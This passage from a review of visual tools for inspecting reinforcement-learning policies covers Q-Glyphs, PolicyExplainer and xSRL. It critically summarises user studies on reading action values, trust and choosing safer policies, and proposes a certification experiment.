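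For Push-T, a simple task in which a dot pushes a T-shaped block across a flat surface, Song and colleagues draw ten candidate paths on the scene as dashed lines, with stronger colours for higher values. This is easy to read because the actions are movements in a plane. However, the drawing shows only the candidates, so if all ten were bad, one would still appear to be the best. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on the quality of the candidates.

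Seven-dimensional actions must be projected onto two dimensions to fit on a flat map. Song and colleagues use *principal component analysis* to find the two directions in which the data vary most, then plot each candidate action as a point on a value map, where yellow regions mark high values and purple regions mark low ones. Candidates that differ mainly in a discarded direction appear in nearly the same place. For example, if the gripper setting varies little among the candidates, a movement with an open gripper could appear beside the same movement with a closed one, although only one of them picks up the object.

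Song and colleagues also plot movements from human demonstrations on the map. They conclude that the value head's estimates are reasonable because these movements lie in the high-value regions, though not at the highest points. This is weak evidence, since the training method includes a term that raises the values of demonstrated actions and lowers those of actions the policy proposes.

The robot's results are a better test. On LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, the controller succeeded in 98.6% of attempts when it picked the highest-valued candidate, 93.8% when it generated only one candidate, and 84.9% when it picked one of five at random. Random picking did worst partly because the controller deliberately leaves some candidates noisy. The values therefore help rank candidates, but these results do not show that the colours between the points are accurate.

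### Policies trained without action values

Song and colleagues trained their value head only after training and freezing the part of the network that proposes movements. An engineer can likewise learn action values for an existing policy that never had them, using records of its behaviour, as Shefin and colleagues do with their critics for reward and risk.

Many other policies are trained by *actor-critic* methods, together with a critic that estimates V(s), the value of a state, but not separate values for the actions. Rupprecht and colleagues could search for states with a low expected return because their driving agent had such a critic. A heat map can show V(s) directly. With a model of the task, a program can also calculate the action values from the Bellman equation, using V(s′) in place of the highest action value in the next state. In the first section's wet-road example, the value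 of 85 for the state after a failed acceleration would then come from the critic. A program could fill in a whole Q-Glyph this way, one action at a time, but any errors in V(s) would carry over into the spikes.

Without a critic or a model, a display can still show the policy's action probabilities, if the policy has them. It can also show PolicyExplainer's decision tree, which needs only the chosen action in each state. Neither shows how bad the alternatives are.

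A critic that an engineer adds later estimates the results of each action, not how the policy chose between them. Suppose the critic gives a left turn the value 60 and a right turn 40, but the policy always turns right. The policy is not undecided, because it never used these values. Either turning left would work better or the critic is wrong, and the engineer can find out which by simulating both turns.

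## What have studies with users and experts found?

Groß and colleagues tested their tool with 20 people who already knew about Markov decision processes, policies and neural-network training. Each received a manual and spent one or two hours using the tool to examine policies for three Racetrack maps. They looked for weaknesses in single policies, compared several policies at once, and then rated the glyphs and the tool. Other researchers have tested different displays, and their results are less directly relevant to Q-Glyphs.

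### Finding weak regions and reading values

The questions about single policies were multiple choice and asked where a policy was weak or dangerous. Participants chose correct answers 84% of the time. Most could judge a policy's quality and find regions where it was undecided.

Participants then used Q-Glyphs to find regions where further training had made a policy worse. They correctly identified 80% of the candidate regions that the researchers suggested, and 95% of their answers were correct when they had to find such regions themselves. Participants searching freely could name the most obvious region and stop, so the higher score doesn't show that the glyphs made the second task easier. It also doesn't measure how many regions they missed.

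The 84% has a similar gap. If it is the share of correct options that participants ticked, someone who ticked every option would score 100%, and Groß and colleagues do not report how often participants flagged a region that was fine. They also had no comparison group, so the study cannot show how well participants would have done with plain arrows or recorded runs.

Participants looked at Chosen Action glyphs and Q-Glyphs, then chose among nine values for the discount factor. According to the paper, 43% chose 0.95 and 38% chose 0.99. These percentages do not fit 20 people, since each person would count for 5%, but they would fit 9 and 8 answers out of 21. Groß and colleagues consider both values good, because 0.95 gives the shortest routes and 0.99 gives policies that get stuck less often. About 80% of participants picked a good value, compared with the 22% expected from guessing. This is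 the study's best evidence that the glyphs convey something useful about a policy's quality.

The glyphs left it unclear which of the two values was better. In their own demonstration, Groß and colleagues used Q-Glyphs to choose 0.99, but slightly more participants preferred 0.95. Participants also compared policies trained with different random seeds. Groß and colleagues report that everyone did this well but give no score.

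The stacks caused the most trouble. Participants answered twelve questions on a scale from 1 to 5, three of them about stacks: how easily they could see the directions of the glyphs, inspect Chosen Action glyphs, and recognise the chosen action in a Q-Glyph. Groß and colleagues attribute the difficulty to participants' short time with the tool. Practice may help, but it cannot change the tilted view or the similar colours of neighbouring layers.

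Larger experiments give a better idea of how well people read many glyphs at once. In *Out of the Plane*, van Onzenoodt, Vázquez and Ropinski recruited 912 people online and showed them pictures that each contained 100 glyphs, made from real public data. Each glyph encoded between 3 and 13 values. Some participants saw star glyphs, whose tips were joined by an outline, and others saw flower glyphs, which have a separate petal for each value. A petal grows longer and wider as its value rises.

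People found outliers, meaning glyphs with unusual values anywhere in the picture, more successfully with flower glyphs. An engineer does something similar when searching a Racetrack map for a state whose action values look odd. The Q-Glyph's spikes are separate, like a flower glyph's petals, but the base of each spike keeps the same width. The experiment does not show whether the flower glyph's advantage came from its separate petals or from their growing width.

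People could also read single values from both kinds of glyph, but with considerable uncertainty. A map of Q-Glyphs is therefore better for finding a strange state than for telling a value of 85 from one of 90. Earlier perception research, which van Onzenoodt and colleagues summarise, found that people judge lengths more accurately than colours, so values should be easier to read from the Q-Glyph's spikes than from PolicyExplainer's coloured swatches.

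### Preference, understanding and trust

In the Q-Glyph study, 11 of the 20 participants (55%) liked the Chosen Action glyph best, although it shows no action values. Another six (30%), mostly the more experienced participants, preferred the Q-Glyph. If 17 people chose between the two glyphs by tossing a coin, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time.

Even a clear preference for one glyph would not show that it leads to better judgements. Van Onzenoodt and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Keck and colleagues in which people searched regular arrangements of glyphs for the highest and lowest values. They were faster with star glyphs but preferred flower glyphs because these were new to them.

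Most of the evidence for PolicyExplainer also consists of opinions. Mishra and colleagues recruited ten computer science graduate students who knew little or nothing about reinforcement learning. Each student used both PolicyExplainer and a text-based system that answers the same kinds of question by listing all the conditions under which the policy takes an action. The policy drove a taxi on a five-by-five grid to pick up a passenger and take them to a destination.

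The students read three explanations of each kind with each system and told the researcher when they thought they had understood. The table gives the average times in seconds.

| Question | PolicyExplainer | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Why this action? | 39.7 | 97.8 |
| Why not that action? | 58.5 | 86.9 |
| When does the policy take this action? | 56.2 | 55.8 |

The times for text are unreliable because several students gave up, one of whom said that the text explanations "made no sense". On a scale from 1 to 7, all ten students gave PolicyExplainer a 6 or 7 for being easy to understand, being easy to process mentally and increasing their trust in the agent. Only one of the 30 corresponding ratings for text was as high as 6.

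Nobody tested whether the students had understood correctly, for example by asking them to predict the taxi's next move. The higher trust ratings are also hard to interpret, because a good display should raise trust in a sound policy and lower it in a faulty one, and the students had seen only one taxi policy when they gave their ratings. The comparison was also not only between pictures and words, because students could consult PolicyExplainer's other panels while reading its explanations.

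Afterwards, the students explored PolicyExplainer freely for ten minutes, and four found the action values intuitive. One student noticed that two moves had the same value because both led to the destination in the same number of steps, and explained that two others had slightly lower values because they would waste a step and leave the taxi where it was. This student had no training in the field but reasoned correctly from the action values, though in a task where a wrong move wastes only one step.

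### Noticing planted errors

Huang and colleagues tested whether people notice specific faults by planting errors in what they showed them. They divided 72 people recruited online into six groups. Five groups saw a few situations from the video game Pong, presented as a policy's critical states, and the action the policy would take in each. One set was correct. In the others, an important situation was missing, an unimportant one was included (in a mild and a more serious version), or the policy moved its paddle the wrong way. The sixth group saw no situations and learned only that the policy won 95% of its games.

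Everyone rated their trust in the policy and decided whether to take control in each of six situations. They had judged how critical these situations were before learning anything about the policy. People who had seen the wrong action gave clearly lower ratings for trust, for willingness to use the policy and for its ability to manage without help. A missing or superfluous situation did not lower these ratings significantly. People in those groups took control somewhat more often, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.11).

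The weak response to missing situations matters because some of the worst faults in a value display are omissions. The only sign that the driving agent in the previous section was dangerous to pedestrians was their absence from the generated pictures. Huang and colleagues had only about 12 people per group, so they could have missed a moderate effect. Still, their results give no reason to expect that people will reliably notice what a display leaves out.

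People also intervened unnecessarily. Almost half of those who had seen the correct set took control in a critical situation, even though they had watched the policy handle a similar one well. Counting only the errors people caught would not have revealed these interventions.

In their 2025 traffic study, Gros and colleagues compared a complete tool with plain traces. They paid 68 students €20 each and split them into two equal groups. One group used the near-collision map with its rings, filters and detailed view of each run. The other saw only traces, with marks where chance had affected the car. These traces did not show velocities or accelerations and did not highlight the critical states.

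In the first part, the students had 20 minutes to assign seven situations to seven classes. Each class specified whether the situation was critical and what happened, such as an avoidable accident, an accident caused by a slippery road, or no accident thanks to luck. The distinctions are subtle. Even the paper describes one example as an unavoidable accident in a caption and as an accident caused by chance in the text.

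The group with the tool did better on all except one of the reported questions, but no difference was statistically significant (the smallest p-value was 0.08). The results cover only six of the seven situations. The paper's introduction nevertheless lists better classification among the findings.

In the second part, the students had 30 minutes to find one example of each class and explain why it belonged there. Students using the tool gave about 15% more correct answers, and 90% of their correct answers also had an accurate explanation, which Gros and colleagues describe as a 22% improvement. The differences were significant at the 99% level, with a medium effect for correct answers and a large effect for correct answers with an accurate explanation.

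Part of this advantage comes from the tool marking critical states by the same definition that the students had to apply. The group with plain traces had to work out each car's speed and possible collisions. Two expert users graded the answers, and Gros and colleagues do not report whether the graders knew which group an answer came from.

This study supports Q-Glyphs only indirectly, because its tool shows no action values. Like the glyph tool, however, it lets users start from a map and open individual runs. The study gives good evidence that such a map helps people find dangerous situations within a time limit. It does not show whether glyphs of action values would help as much as counts of near-collisions.

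### Choosing the safer policy

Two studies come close to testing inspectors' decisions about whether to trust a policy. In their main experiment, Huang and colleagues trained two policies to steer a car past slower traffic on a motorway. The better policy crashed only slightly less often, about once in 700 steps compared with once in 640, but the worse one failed in a few simple situations that the better one could handle.

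All 60 participants, again recruited online, saw both policies. A third saw ten critical states for each policy, a third watched a one-minute recording of each, and the rest saw how each policy acted in randomly chosen states. Huang and colleagues had selected the critical states by their action values, but participants did not see those values.

People who had seen critical states tended to trust the better policy more, but the difference was not significant. When asked how likely they were to take control in particular situations, they said they were significantly more likely to take it from the worse policy (p = 0.001). The two other groups did not distinguish between the policies in this way. A researcher who had asked only about trust might have concluded that critical states made no difference.

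In the same experiment, people who had seen critical states were less likely than the others to take control from either policy, including the worse one. Huang and colleagues present this as greater trust. However, the worse policy fails in two of the seven important situations, and leaving it in charge there would be a mistake. The results are combined across all seven, so they don't show whether people intervened often enough in those two.

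The xSRL study was much larger. Shefin and colleagues recruited 270 people, some from among their university's students and some online, and assigned 30 to each of nine groups. The groups differed in the explanation they saw and in the safety method that protected the agent. One explanation gave only the estimated reward and risk in particular states, another was a graph of the agent's behaviour without these values, and the third was the full xSRL graph with these values included. Two of the safety methods, AdvExRL and RRL-MF, use a separate safety policy, while the third, SQRL, trains for the task and for safety together.

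Participants had to choose the safer of two agents under attack, one with a safety method and one without. The table shows how many chose correctly. The last row combines the three groups above it.

| Safety method | Reward and risk values only | Graph only | Graph with values |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvExRL | 40% | 83% | 70% |
| RRL-MF | 93% | 90% | 90% |
| SQRL | 77% | 80% | 83% |
| All three | 70% | 84% | 81% |

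Guessing would give 50%, so most groups did well. But participants had also watched videos in which the unprotected agent failed under attack and the protected one succeeded, and they could have answered from the videos alone. Because no group saw only the videos, the scores do not show how much the explanations contributed.

The comparison between the two kinds of graph is more informative, because everyone in it saw videos and a graph. Adding reward and risk values did not help people choose the safer agent, with 73 out of 90 right with the values and 76 without them. The values may have helped slightly with three other questions, about what the agent would do in a risky state, why it had acted as it did, and whether it would reach the goal safely. For agents with a safety method, 77.4% of answers were correct with the full xSRL graph and 73.7% with the plain one, but this difference of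 ten answers out of 270 could easily be due to chance. For agents without a safety method, 60.4% of answers were correct with either graph.

When shown only the values, people answered 48.1% of these questions correctly for unprotected agents, well below the score for either graph. Seeing the values for a few risky states was evidently less useful than seeing how the agent moved between kinds of state. This supports Groß and colleagues' decision to combine their glyphs with a map and traces instead of relying on single glyphs.

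Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. In the group that chose the safer agent only 40% of the time, the reported share of confident answers was 52.6%, compared with 44.8% in one of the groups that were right 90% of the time. An engineer who feels certain after using a display therefore still needs to check the conclusion.

### Who counted as an expert?

In the Q-Glyph study, the experts were people who knew how engineers train such policies. Groß and colleagues do not report that any of the participants had certified a safety-critical system, although the tool is meant for certification. The studies of critical states, traffic and xSRL used students or people recruited online. Tests with such participants can show whether a display is readable, but they may lack an engineer's knowledge of where accidents tend to happen.

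The three specialists who tried PolicyExplainer were closer to its intended users. They were HIV and vaccine researchers with at least four years of experience, some of it clinical, and none knew the technical side of reinforcement learning. Over several weeks, they exchanged emails with Mishra and colleagues, took part in video interviews and explored a simulated HIV treatment policy. While exploring, each specialist decided what to look at and someone who knew the tool operated it, so the sessions showed how specialists think but not whether they could use the tool alone.

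All three found it easy to understand. One said that the "Why not?" questions made them consider other possible treatments. Another wanted doctors to be able to correct the policy so that it would adapt to individual patients. Mishra and colleagues did not ask the participants to find a bad recommendation or compare the policy's choices with a known good treatment. Their comments are therefore weak evidence about whether doctors would make better decisions after seeing the values of the alternatives.

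One specialist suggested showing confidence values instead of action values. This is reasonable, because a doctor wants to know how likely a treatment is to be right. But a program cannot simply convert action values into confidence values. A "90% confident" label calculated from the differences between action values would look like a tested probability without being one.

Experts can also be too involved in a tool's development to judge it independently. *DRLViz* (Jaunet, Vuillemot and Wolf, 2019) displays an agent's memory of what it has seen earlier in a video game. Three reinforcement-learning researchers tried it, one of whom had helped design the display and had built both the agent and its task. The session consisted of a ten-minute demonstration, 35 minutes of exploration and a discussion, with no scored tasks.

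The session still showed how an expert's first reading can be wrong. One researcher found a part of the memory that changed when the agent saw a green piece of armour, and concluded that it recorded this event. He then saw in other runs that a red piece had the same effect, so he revised his explanation. Jaunet and colleagues treat such findings as hypotheses to test outside the tool. The same caution applies to an engineer's first explanation of an odd Q-Glyph.

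In aviation, the ACAS X policy plot surprised TCAS veterans, which shows that experienced people can learn something new from a display. But Kochenderfer and colleagues did not measure whether the plot improved anyone's judgement of the system's safety.

The table compares the studies by who took part, what the display was compared with and what the researchers measured.

| Study | People | Comparison | What the researchers measured | Action values shown? |
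|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groß and colleagues | 20 who knew reinforcement learning | None | Correct answers about regions and policies, ratings | Yes |
| Mishra and colleagues, students | 10 computer scientists | Text explanations | Time, ratings | Yes |
| Mishra and colleagues, specialists | 3 HIV and vaccine researchers | Text explanations | Comments | Yes |
| Gros and colleagues | 68 students | Plain traces | Situations classified, found and explained | No |
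| Huang and colleagues, Pong | 72 recruited online | A win rate | Trust, taking control | No |
| Huang and colleagues, driving | 60 recruited online | A recording or random states | Trust, taking control | No |
| Shefin and colleagues | 270 students and people recruited online | Values or graph alone | Predictions, reasons, choice of the safer agent | Reward and risk |
| Jaunet and colleagues | 3 reinforcement-learning researchers | None | Comments | No |

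The two studies with the strongest comparisons, on traffic and critical states, did not show people any action values. Shefin and colleagues showed participants action values and scored their choice between a safe and an unsafe agent, but the participants had already seen what happened to both. None of the studies had engineers approve or reject a mixture of sound and faulty policies based on action values.

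### Why the cost of an error matters

This gap is common in research on visual displays. In *Toward a Logic of Generalization about Visualization as a Decision Aid*, Kale (2025) divides a decision into two steps. A person first uses the display to form a belief about the world, then chooses an action based on how good or bad each possible result would be. Most researchers study the first step. They often measure how people interpret a display and then speculate about the decisions it would support.

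In mathematical terms, the best action is the one with the highest value of

Σ u(ω, a) · π(ω | s)

where s is the display, π(ω | s) is the probability that the person assigns to the state of the world ω after seeing it, and u(ω, a) is the benefit of action a if ω is true. For a policy inspection, ω could be "faulty" or "sound", and the action could be to approve or reject.

Suppose approving a faulty policy carries a loss of 10 units and rejecting a sound one carries a loss of 1, because the team has to spend more time on it. An engineer who believes the policy is faulty with probability p expects to lose 10p by approving it and 1 − p by rejecting it, so approval is better only if p is below 1/11, or about 9%. If the two losses were equal, the limit would be 50%. Two engineers who weigh the errors differently could therefore read a Q-Glyph the same way, agree that the policy has a 20% chance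 of being faulty, and correctly reach opposite verdicts.

If a study does not specify how bad each kind of mistake would be, participants have to imagine this for themselves. Kale describes an experiment on bus arrival times in which researchers asked passengers about their preferences, then based the experiment's rewards on the answers. Researchers could similarly ask certification engineers how much worse it is to approve a dangerous policy than to delay a safe one.

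### A test of safety verdicts

A suitable experiment could use Racetrack, where model checking can establish how safe each policy really is. It might work as follows:

1. The researchers train 24 policies, of which 12 are sound and 12 have planted faults. Some faulty policies never practise part of the map, some never practise approaching a certain corner at speed, and others learn on a dry road but have to drive on a wet one.
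2. They measure each policy's crash and goal probabilities from many positions and velocities, and replace any policy that does not clearly belong in its group. Some of the sound policies should have strange values for actions they never take, so that their glyphs look alarming although they drive safely.
3. They divide engineers at random into three groups. One group gets only traces, another also gets Chosen Action glyphs, and the third gets Q-Glyphs and traces. All groups have the same training and the same time, and can start a trace from any position and velocity.
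4. Each engineer inspects 12 policies, six sound and six faulty, without knowing how many are faulty. For each policy, the engineer approves or rejects it, estimates the probability that it is faulty, and marks the state where any mistake begins.

The first group needs to be able to choose its own starting points. If its members could see only ordinary runs from the start line, the glyph groups might do better because they had access to unusual states, not because of the glyphs. Comparing the second and third groups would show whether the other eight action values add anything to the chosen action.

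The researchers should report missed faults and false alarms separately. The table shows made-up results for 12 faulty and 12 sound policies. With traces alone, engineers catch 60% of the faults and wrongly reject 10% of the sound policies. With Q-Glyphs, they catch 80% but wrongly reject 40%.

| | Traces only | Q-Glyphs and traces |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty policies approved | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Sound policies rejected | 1.2 | 4.8 |
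| Total errors | 6.0 | 7.2 |
| Total cost if approving a faulty policy costs 10 and rejecting a sound one costs 1 | 49.2 | 28.8 |

Traces lead to fewer errors, but Q-Glyphs lead to a much lower cost. The ranking can reverse again outside the experiment, where faults may be rarer. If only 10 in 100 policies were faulty, the same engineers would incur a cost of 49 with traces and 56 with Q-Glyphs, because most of the policies they reject would be sound. The researchers should therefore publish both error rates, so that readers can apply their own costs and estimates of how common faults are.

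The marked states would show whether engineers rejected a faulty policy for the right reason. An engineer who rejects it because of a harmless black patch, but overlooks a fatal corner, is right only by luck and would give the training team the wrong advice. The estimated probabilities would show whether engineers' confidence matches their accuracy. If it does, about one in five of the policies they give a 20% chance of being faulty should be faulty.

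Such an experiment would need only dozens of people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 75% correct verdicts, each group would need about 150 verdicts, which 13 engineers could provide by judging 12 policies each. In practice each group would need more engineers, perhaps twice as many, because verdicts by the same person tend to be similar. Finding that many people who approve control software would probably be harder than building the test.

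The results should also be broken down by type of fault. Q-Glyphs are most likely to help when the network gives a wrong action only a slightly higher value than the right one, because the glyph shows the near-tie. When the network gives a fatal action a high value and all the others low ones, the glyph shows a long, clear spike in the wrong direction. Engineers who trust it might approve that policy more often than those who see only the traces.
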